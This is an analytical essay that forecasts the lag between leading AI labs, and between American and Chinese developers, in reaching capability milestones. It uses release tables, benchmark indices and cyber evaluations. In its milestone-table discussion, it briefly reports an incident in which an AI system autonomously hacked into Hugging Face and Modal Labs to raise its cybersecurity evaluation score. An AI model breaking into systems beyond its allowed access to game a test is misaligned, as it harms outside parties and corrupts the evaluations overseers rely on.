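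Studies at the time mostly found that pioneers had an advantage. In the most widely used database of businesses, pioneers held an average market share of 29%. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, distrusted this figure because the database contained only surviving firms and let them describe themselves, so 52% claimed to be pioneers. They used old magazines and books to work out who had sold first in 36 product categories, from cameras to light beer. Of those pioneers, 47% had failed, the average market share was 10%, and only 11% still led their market. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

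Golder and Tellis's "early leaders", the firms with the largest share once a market started to grow quickly, did well. They entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer, only 8% of them failed, and more than half still led.

Later research also weakened the case for first-mover advantage. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes a 1997 analysis which found that studies were far more likely to favour pioneers if they measured success by market share, and a 2003 paper which found that being first lowered long-run profits. Lieberman himself concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". The closest parallel to AI is probably in a 2016 study of European mobile phone companies. The pioneers of second-generation networks had advantages in both market share and profit, but lost both when the third generation arrived.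 AI developers replace their models several times a year, so their rivals get similar chances to catch up far more often.

Still, these studies measure market share and survival over years or decades, and a milestone forecast needs a lag in days.

### Nine milestones

Some AI milestones are events with a date, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For general ability, the Epoch Capabilities Index provides a common scale. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) explains that the index estimates how capable a model must be to score 50% on each benchmark, and how sharply scores rise around that point. It then gives each model the single capability score that best predicts all its benchmark results. A new record on the index can serve as a milestone, which a second lab reaches when it releases a model that scores at least as high.

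The table uses public dates. The three index rows use Epoch AI's published scores and release dates, except for OpenAI's date in the Gemini 3 Pro row, which is based on scaling01's lag figures for GPT-5.3-Codex.

| Milestone | First lab | Second lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model at GPT-4's level | OpenAI, 14 March 2023 | Google, 8 February 2024 | 331 days |
| Reasoning model | OpenAI (o1-preview), 12 September 2024 | Google, 19 December 2024 | 98 days |
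| Index score of o3 (146.8) | OpenAI, 16 April 2025 | xAI, 9 July 2025 | 84 days |
| Olympiad gold | OpenAI, 19 July 2025 | Google, 21 July 2025 | 2 days |
| Index score of GPT-5 (150.0) | OpenAI, 7 August 2025 | Google, 18 November 2025 | 103 days |
| Index score of Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | Google, 18 November 2025 | OpenAI, about 5 February 2026 | about 79 days |
| Strong hacking ability | Anthropic, 7 April 2026 | OpenAI, by 30 July 2026 | at most 114 days |
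| 50% on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI, 2 September 2026 | Anthropic, 28 September 2026 | 26 days |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up | OpenAI, 8 September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher and an academic, 20 November 2026 | 73 days |

The median gap is 84 days, and the range is 2 to 331 days. Two of the rows are less certain than the others. The hacking row starts with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview. OpenAI has not matched it on a shared test, so the evidence that it caught up comes from an incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published on 30 July, describes an AI system autonomously breaking into Hugging Face and Modal Labs, two companies that serve AI developers, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause model training, which suggests that the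 system was OpenAI's. If so, OpenAI had strong hacking ability by the end of July at the latest, and perhaps much earlier.

Credit for the method behind the fluid-equation row is disputed. OpenAI's September proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool couldn't have influenced its model. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a different and stronger result, which needs no outside force. If Buckmaster is right about the method, the group that published second had the idea first, and the 73-day gap doesn't measure how long it took to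 catch up.

Dropping both rows leaves the median at 84 days, so the dispute doesn't affect the forecast much. The selection of milestones is a bigger problem. The table excludes capabilities that no second lab has matched yet, which biases the gaps towards the short side.

A second leading lab took 331 days, about eleven months, to follow GPT-4, and no later gap has been nearly as long. The gap has shrunk less when measured in capability. At the long-run rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon grows 2.9-fold in 331 days. At METR's latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, it grows 1.7-fold in 84 days. Rivals now catch up in about a quarter as many days, but the lead they close is still about half as large in doublings.

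Voters who compare chatbots side by side see even less difference. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a site where people pick the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means winning about 53% of their comparisons. Everyday answers are a poor test of hard capabilities, and xAI, which ranked second on the site, had scored no more than 11% on ARC-AGI-3 by November.

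### From lags to a twelve-month forecast

A forecaster can turn these gaps into a probability. Suppose one lab reaches the milestone within the window and every day is equally likely. For a lag of *g* days, the follower makes the same window unless the leader arrives in the last *g* days, so:

P(second lab in the window, given a first) = 1 − (average gap ÷ 365)

The nine gaps average 101 days, which gives 72%. This rises to 80% without GPT-4, whose gap comes from a period with slower releases and fewer serious competitors.

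The chance that a second lab follows before the window closes depends heavily on how much time is left. Of the nine followers, eight arrived within six months of the leader, five within 90 days and two within 30. If the first lab reaches a milestone in early June, a second is very likely to do so by New Year, but if the first gets there in early December, a second is unlikely to follow in time. Milestones on a steep trend are more likely to fall late in the window than a random date would be, because the score needs time to climb, so the 72% figure is too high for them.

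These lags are for the quickest rival, and a particular rival usually takes longer. xAI passed o3's index score 84 days after o3's release, while Google took 216 days and Anthropic 222. Meta is neither first nor second in any row. The probability that Anthropic will match OpenAI within the year is therefore lower than the probability that at least one rival will.

### Whether the leader stays in front

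OpenAI reached the first five milestones in the table before any other lab, Google was first to the sixth, Anthropic to the seventh, and OpenAI to the last two. The leader at one milestone also led at the next in five of eight cases, which gives a 60% chance of a repeat under Laplace's rule.

The list probably favors OpenAI, because people began treating "a model at GPT-4's level" and "a reasoning model" as milestones only after OpenAI had built them. The index rows have a milder form of this bias, since each takes its threshold from a model that had just set a record. Three milestones were recognized before any lab reached them: the olympiad gold, the ARC-AGI-3 score and the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI was first at all three, but it was ahead by two days on one, and another is in dispute.

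A wider count by Globaia, a site that charts AI progress, shows more turnover, with the record on the Epoch index changing hands between labs 12 times since GPT-4, or about once every three or four months. This is compatible with the table, because a lab can lose the record and win it back between two rows. Together, the two counts suggest giving the current leader roughly even odds of being first at the next milestone, well above the 32% that Manifold's traders once gave OpenAI for ARC-AGI-3.

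That is a modest first-mover advantage, and moving first may not be the cause. A lab with more money, staff and chips will tend to win several milestones in a row even if each win does nothing for the next. Researchers on pioneering firms also had trouble separating these two explanations and never fully solved the problem, and nine rows are too few to do so here.

### What public dates hide

Golder and Tellis distinguish a product pioneer, the first firm with a working model or sample, from a market pioneer, the first firm to sell. In their data, the first sale often came years after the first working model or sample. Among AI labs the delay is weeks or months, about as long as the gap between the first leading lab and the second.

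Mythos Preview has at least three possible dates. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access from 24 February 2026, though perhaps to a different version from the one Anthropic later documented. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post critical of Anthropic, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and so probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

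The effect on a measured gap is simple arithmetic:

public gap = true gap + follower's holding time − leader's holding time

If both labs hold their models for the same time before publishing, the gap between their publication dates equals the gap between the dates they reached the capability. If Anthropic had the hacking ability on 24 February and OpenAI published as soon as it could, the upper limit in that row rises from 114 days to 156. If OpenAI also waited six weeks, the limit stays at 114. Outsiders rarely know how long either lab waited, and an error of 42 days is half the median gap.

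Holding time probably shortened the public gap even more for OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024 and released it to customers on 16 April 2025. xAI matched it 201 days after the announcement, but only 84 days after the release. The announcement date is better for judging when the capability first existed, and the release date for judging when outsiders could check it. OpenAI and Google attempted the same olympiad problems, so the true gap between them was close to zero. OpenAI had former medallists mark its answers and announced the result at once, while Google waited for the contest's own markers.

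Legal worries can also lead labs to hold finished models longer. In July 2026, scaling01 speculated that OpenAI and Anthropic were keeping back their strongest models because the rules for releasing systems with dangerous cyber or biological skills were uncertain, and that GPT-6 had already finished training. GPT-6 Astra came out within seven weeks.

Releases also come close together. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts the main releases of seven labs, two of them Chinese. The average interval between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024 and 14 in 2025. The first half of 2026 had 23 releases, or one every eight days. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as released between 13 November and 11 December 2025. At this pace, a gap of two or three weeks between the first lab and the second may only reflect whose release was scheduled next.

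The measured gap between labs can depend on very small differences in score. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 146.2 on the index in June 2025, just below o3's 146.8, and the error ranges of the two scores overlap almost completely. Counting that as a match cuts the time another lab took to match o3 from 84 days to 50. Opus 4.5 fell 0.07 points short of GPT-5's score. A forecasting question will resolve more cleanly if its threshold isn't exactly another model's score.

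The public gaps are still useful despite these problems, but a gap of three months is consistent with a true lag between leading labs of either one month or five. Forecasts should therefore specify public release wherever the question allows.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay that comes close to testing how much one leading lab matters. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story, reports that the company moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model acts as people intend. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would grow if safety progress fell short. He called six weeks "substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few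 months apart. The table supports this, since 42 days is half the median gap and longer than two of the nine gaps.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities across the whole field by a median of two to three days, according to Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly understates the effect.

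The gaps in the table allow a rough check. If Anthropic would have reached a milestone first, a six-week delay at Anthropic postpones it by 42 days, or until the next lab gets there, whichever is sooner. Averaged over the nine gaps, that is 36 days. If somebody else would have been first, the delay postpones the milestone by nothing. So the expected postponement is 36 days multiplied by Anthropic's chance of being first:

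- at one in nine, its record in the table: 4 days
- at one in three, an even split with OpenAI and Google: 12 days

Both figures are probably too high, because Anthropic is still running smaller experiments and can keep improving its existing models. Two to three days is believable for a single delay at one lab.

Lifland's team expects a much longer delay from a wait that repeats for each new model. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable ones. If that practice continued throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, the team projects that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants legislators to require of every frontier lab, would delay the first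 milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. The waits add up because each model helps to build the next. These estimates are medians of very wide distributions, and the longest delays assume that the rule covers every incremental improvement from January 2027.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that the original November date was never public and that the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October filing to go public. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 on 9 November. This last point matters most for a forecast. A training run that starts in January affects models due later in 2027, so the delay is a reason to lower Anthropic's chances of being first in the middle of the year, but hardly a reason to change them for the first few months.

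OpenAI's pause in July gives a little direct evidence that one lab can stop briefly without falling behind. By early September the company had become the first to score above 50% on ARC-AGI-3 and had published its Navier–Stokes proof.

The calculation above ignores the labs' influence on one another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The followers in the table had a leader to learn from and fear, so their lags understate how long they would have taken without one. Removing a leading lab entirely could therefore delay the field by more than the median gap of 84 days. A publicly announced six-week delay removes very little of the leader's influence, because its existing models stay on sale for rivals to study.

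## How far Chinese developers trail

The leading American labs have matched one another's milestones after a median of 84 days. Chinese developers, who work under export controls, take longer, but published estimates of their lag range from about six weeks to nine months. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests. The rest of the difference comes from when they were made and how they define one model matching another.

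### Putting models and tests on one scale

Different models have often taken different tests, so raw scores are hard to compare. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, gets round this by giving every student a capability and every question a difficulty on the same scale. It then picks the values that best reproduce the pattern of right and wrong answers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body for AI, treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, and CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of the theory:

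p = σ(θ − δ)

The chance that a model solves a task is p = σ(θ − δ), where θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability, and a model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their capabilities, because the difficulty cancels out.

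CAISI converts θ into points, with 200 points tripling the odds. It gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800.

1. The gap is 1260 − 800 = 460 points.
2. That is 460 ÷ 200 = 2.3 triplings.
3. The odds ratio is 3^2.3, or about 12.

GPT-5.5 has a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and a 58% chance of solving one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time. The margin of error is 28 points for each model, so the ratio of GPT-5.5's odds of success to V4 Pro's could be between about 10 and 16.

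The gap is smaller in averages over whole benchmarks. On a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and V4 Pro 32%, an odds ratio of about five. Every benchmark contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and some that neither can, which narrows the gap between their averages.

The formula's weakness is that it describes a model with a single number. A model that is good at coding but poor at hacking gets an intermediate θ, whose exact value depends on the mix of tests. CAISI gives equal weight to five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same theory to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks.

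### Two months or eight

CAISI converted its points into a time lag by matching V4 Pro to a similar American model, GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. The benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report put V4 Pro level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

CAISI's scores show where the other six months come from. The last column is for GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model that CAISI used to compare costs.

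| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 90% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 74% | 73% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, private) | 78% | 44% | 41% |
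| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles, semi-private) | 79% | 46% | no score |

V4 Pro is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the first three tests but 33 to 39 points behind on the last three. The usual explanation, which has some support, is that Chinese developers train for public tests. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that public benchmark scores directly move the share price of Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. It adds that many labs, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for benchmarks where they are behind.

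But GPT-5.4 mini has almost the same profile as V4 Pro. It does respectably on the public tests and very poorly on hacking and PortBench, although nobody accuses OpenAI of faking its small models' ability. Part of the pattern must come from the tests themselves. A weaker model scores close to a stronger one on any test that both have almost mastered. Competition mathematics is now such a test, so it can't show how far ahead GPT-5.5 is.

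CAISI's figure is also open to doubt. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip rules. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts and spending limits. Still, CAISI fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty setup. V4 Pro also trails by as much on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles come from ARC Prize, as it does on CAISI's own tests. For general ability, a lag of eight months looks closer to the truth than two.

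CAISI's other evaluations give a rough picture of the gap over time. In November 2025, CAISI (2025) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, then the best Chinese model, and found it weaker at hacking and software engineering than GPT-5 and even Opus 4, which had come out over five months before K2 Thinking. By June 2026 the best open-weight model was probably Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rated level with GPT-5.2, a model from six months before. However, GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, no better than V4 Pro.

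### Seven months on the Epoch index

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. For each day in the period, the calculation takes three steps:

1. Find the best score of any Chinese model released so far.
2. Find the last day on which the best American model was no more than one point ahead of that score.
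3. Count the time from that day to the present one.

Measured this way, the lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases something better, and then it drops. Anyone who estimates it on the day of a strong Chinese release will find it near its lowest. Most commentary appears then, because a strong release prompts people to ask whether China has caught up. Averaging the lag over every day avoids this bias.

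The measured lag is sensitive to the one-point rule because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new test results come in, which changes old scores. In the version that ended in December 2025, the best Chinese model was 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, so it did not count as a match. In the May 2026 version, the best Chinese model of the same period, DeepSeek-V3.2, is only 0.8 points below o3 and does count as a match. That revision alone shortens the lag in early December 2025 by roughly two to four months, so an estimate from a single version of the index can be wrong by that much even if the method is sound.

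Chinese developers could stay the same number of months behind and still fall further behind in capability, because the frontier is advancing faster. According to Epoch AI, it has gained 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for earlier kinds of model. A seven-month lag used to correspond to about 3.5 points and now corresponds to about 8, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

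### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July 2026, is a good test of these methods because all of them were applied to it within weeks. Its 2.8 trillion parameters made it by far the largest open-weight model.

Moonshot published K3's results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Fable 5 on 12. All three rivals were less than two months old. In tests run by others, K3 came first on a public ranking of how well models build web pages and matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips. It placed third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, which put it 1.2 to 1.6 months behind.

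scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 on the Epoch index. This is between the scores of GPT-5.3-Codex, released in early February, and GPT-5.4, released in early March, so the lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

The two indices disagree because they include different tests. Agent tests and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, whose makers set the weights by hand without accounting for how hard each test was. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Moonshot's own list was more lopsided, with 24 of its 35 benchmarks testing vision or agents, none testing hacking, biology or chemistry, and little serious mathematics.

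K3 did worst at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two exercises. One simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, the strongest American models reached step 28.5, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven of ten.

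The second exercise gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser and asks it to build working attacks. K3 never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws, on average.

The Chinese models' lag looks worse in scores than in months. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.2 hacks about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. K3 beat GLM-5.2 on both exercises, so in July it was probably no more than five and a half months behind. But scaling01 notes that on the British network exercises alone, GLM-5.2 only equalled Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which would raise that upper limit to nearly eight months. The scores are so far apart because American models improved very quickly at hacking in the spring, above all with Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April.

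The testers called their work preliminary. Their overall estimate of K3's hacking ability comes from a single benchmark. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full capabilities, and the simulated network had no defenders.

### The claim that China had caught up

Claims that Chinese developers had roughly caught up became common in the summer of 2026, including among some well-informed people. The Next Web (2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, describing GLM-5.2 as "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic". Sacks placed it just below Opus 4.8 and about level with GPT-5.5. Only weeks earlier, he had put the American lead at six to nine months.

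The case is stronger than its critics sometimes allow. The words "currently available" matter because Anthropic had not put Mythos Preview on general sale, so a customer choosing a model in July could get similar work from a Chinese one for much less money. K3's results two weeks later seemed to confirm this. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, accept that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue.

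Some argue that Chinese models have caught up only on a particular set of tasks. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75%, against 81% for GPT-5.5 and 87% for Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, against 78% for GPT-5.5 and 61% for Opus 4.8. thezvi, in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, put the model four to seven months behind by public release date, excluding Mythos, and treated its benchmark scores as a ceiling on its real ability. Followers look closest to the leaders on tests from the era that is ending, and Cloutier and colleagues argue that a fixed set of tests misleads because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

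*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that Artificial Analysis's rebuilt index, published on 28 October, gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under the old version and 12 points behind under the new one, with Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 at 58. K3.1 Pro still beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at the command line, but on the science version of that benchmark it scored 34%, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra.

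The new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, so private questions may not be the only reason a near-tie became a clear gap even though the models' abilities had not changed.

The smallest figure in circulation comes from Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap between the best American and Chinese chatbots at 2.7% in March, based on ratings from a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives those ratings as 1,503 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview.

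A percentage gap between ratings means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 to every rating would have cut the gap to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 39-point gap means that people preferred the American model in about 56% of comparisons, but it doesn't show the lag in months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3%, "the lowest on record". If that figure also comes from the voting site, the gap wasn't the lowest, since DeepSeek-R1 trailed the top American model by only 5 points in February 2025.

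### Looking back and looking forward

All these estimates are backward-looking lags, but a milestone forecast usually needs the forward-looking lag, which is the time a follower will take to match something the leader has just done.

If both sides improve at the same steady rate, the two lags are equal. They come apart when the leader speeds up or jumps. A rough formula for the wait is:

months still to wait = 12 × (leader's score − follower's score) ÷ follower's points per year

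Moonshot's K3, released in July, scored 5.5 points below Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 estimated at 161. Moonshot had been gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that rate it would close the gap in a little under five months. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, more than three months before K3 came out, so Moonshot would match its score about eight months after that announcement.

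scaling01's fitted trends give slightly longer waits. They have Moonshot reaching Mythos's level on 23 December 2026, 8.6 months after its announcement, and Z.ai on 31 December, 8.8 months after. So Chinese developers reached the American level of early 2026 in about five months and were on course to need about nine for the level of April. The second figure is the one that matters for whether a Chinese lab makes the same twelve-month window as the leader.

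This estimate is also much less certain. The 90% range for the two companies together is 6.6 to 12.5 months. A single trend through the best Chinese models from any company gives 11 months, with a range of 8.7 to 14.4. Each trend rests on only a few releases, and one unusually good model could beat all the trends.

Hacking offers one early sign of a faster match. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's own tests of GLM-5.3, released in August. On the Chrome exercise described above, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4%, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4%. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2%. The comparison is loose because Z.ai's setup seems a little more generous than CAISI's, under which GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%. Even so, Z.ai came close to Mythos Preview on this one test in less than five months. By then, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 had reached 78%.

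On another hacking benchmark, CyberGym, Z.ai reported a score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, the best of any model and just ahead of Mythos 5. CyberGym tests whether a model can find and confirm flaws in source code, while the Chrome exercise requires a working attack on hardened software. A forecaster who relied on CyberGym would conclude that China had caught up.

### Open-weight models and closed ones

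Many estimates of China's lag measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open and the leading American ones closed. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one on its index by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025.

These lags are shorter than the seven months for China partly because the rule for a match is lenient. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch AI refitted the index on many random resamples of the benchmark results. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the refits, so an open model that is probably weaker can still count as equal. If the rule instead requires the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag grows from four months to six.

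In the same data, the open models were 8 points behind on average, with a 90% range of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, that gives a third estimate of the lag, about seven months, with a range of six to nine. Epoch AI suspects that even its own estimate is too short, since open models do worse on private tests and the closed labs don't always release their best models.

Chinese models are also becoming less consistently open-weight. Alibaba sells Qwen 4 only as an online service. Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro before it published the weights, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights because of the model's hacking ability. Counting only models whose weights were out lowers the best score on the new Artificial Analysis index in late October from 46 to 32. A forecasting question that requires downloadable weights therefore needs a longer assumed lag than one that accepts any Chinese model.

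### November and December 2026

The most recent estimates cluster around six or seven months, but several share a source and so count as one measurement. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026), published on 1 December, gives 6.5 months across dozens of tests. According to Heffernan, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, had also put the lead at around 6.5 months, using the Epoch index. Two days later, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gave six to seven months, also starting from Epoch AI.

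Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months "in intelligence" between GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5. The figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which found that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index and scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. That makes it a sound estimate for hacking milestones, but it doesn't measure general ability.

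Tom's Hardware's headline figure, a lag of up to nine months, is a forecast. It assumes that Chinese labs start three to six months behind, an estimate the article attributes to Mozilla, and that tighter limits on chips and distillation will slow them. The article also reports one current measurement that shows the gap widening. On the Artificial Analysis index in late November, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had 65 points and K3.1 Pro had 47, an 18-point gap that was up from 12 about a month earlier. Most of that growth came from one American release on 9 November, and a strong Chinese model could reverse it as quickly.

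ChinaTalk adds about two months to the public lag because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. That would make the true lag eight or nine months. The adjustment is reasonable for judging who has a capability, but a forecast that resolves on public releases should leave it out, because holding models back also delays the leader's public release.

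In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (4 December), Qian writes that evaluations have put China months behind all year, yet talk of China catching up has never stopped. Qian attributes that talk to anxiety about losing a race, fed by China's advantages in areas such as electricity and talent that do little for frontier models.

### The spread to carry forward

The lag varies by milestone. The table gives ranges for the time from an American public release to a matching Chinese one, and the chance that both fall in the same year. The chance assumes that the American release is equally likely to fall on any day of the year and that every lag in the range is equally likely.

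| Kind of milestone | Range of lag | Chance of a Chinese match in the same year |
|---|---|---|
| A public coding, web-building or agent test | 1 to 3 months | about 85% |
| A broad index of general ability | 4 to 9 months | about 45% |
| A new frontier ability, on private or very hard tests | 7 to 14 months | about 15% |

The first range comes from K3 on the old Artificial Analysis index. The second covers Epoch AI's average and CAISI's three evaluations. The third is based mostly on scaling01's projections for Mythos Preview. It is the least certain, because GLM-5.3's hacking scores suggest that some hard abilities will arrive sooner. Milestones on a steep trend tend to be reached late in the year, which lowers all three chances.

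## Why a lead lasts or closes

Chinese developers have stayed about seven months behind the American frontier on broad tests while spending far less on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. The essay examines whether a developer with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by inventing better methods, reimplementing other labs' methods, or training on the outputs of their models.

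Any of these closes a gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If a new technique doubles what every lab gets out of a chip, a tenfold gap stays tenfold.

### Inventing faster

Small labs do invent new methods. DeepSeek devised MLA, which cuts the memory a model needs while it runs, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. A shortage of compute also gives a lab a reason to try untested methods. A company whose final training run is many times larger loses many times more if a new method fails, so it tends to stay with methods it knows.

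Epoch AI thinks the reasons for a lead to last are stronger. Labs spend most of their compute on experiments, partly to find out whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one, and a lab with ten times the chips can run far more of them. Some inventions, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, also help more at larger scale. Richer labs can outbid others for researchers. A junior research scientist earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and the American salaries are still about twice as high after adjusting for purchasing power.

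Google and OpenAI produced the Transformer, reasoning models and the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and compute. These companies had the researchers as well as the compute, so their record doesn't prove that compute produced the inventions. But to catch up, a follower would need an invention equivalent to a tenfold increase in compute that the leader couldn't quickly adopt. Epoch AI can name only one recent advance that might be that large, reasoning models, which came from a well-funded lab.

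### Reimplementing other labs' ideas

A small team of academics built RoseTTAFold, a rival to Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor AlphaFold 2, within seven months, knowing only the broad outline of AlphaFold 2's design. DeepMind published the details on 15 July 2021, the day RoseTTAFold's paper came out. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes fit the real ones, RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% and AlphaFold 2 scored 90.2%. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took about 1.4 × 10^21 operations to train, roughly half as many as AlphaFold 2. Nobody knows how much of the difference in accuracy more compute would have removed.

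Reasoning models spread faster. Several labs had one within months of OpenAI's o1. Training DeepSeek's R1 took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for o1, a figure Epoch AI calls a speculative guess. Epoch AI's essayist has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reimplemented the idea about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If so, training, testing and release took up most of the lag that outsiders measured. Rivals may move quickly partly because knowing that something can be done persuades them to put people on it.

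A follower that understood a new method on the day of release might still need three more months for its own training run, and at its recent pace the frontier gains about 3.5 points on the Epoch index in that time. MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs, so they still have to do a lot of their own research even when they pick up ideas from others.

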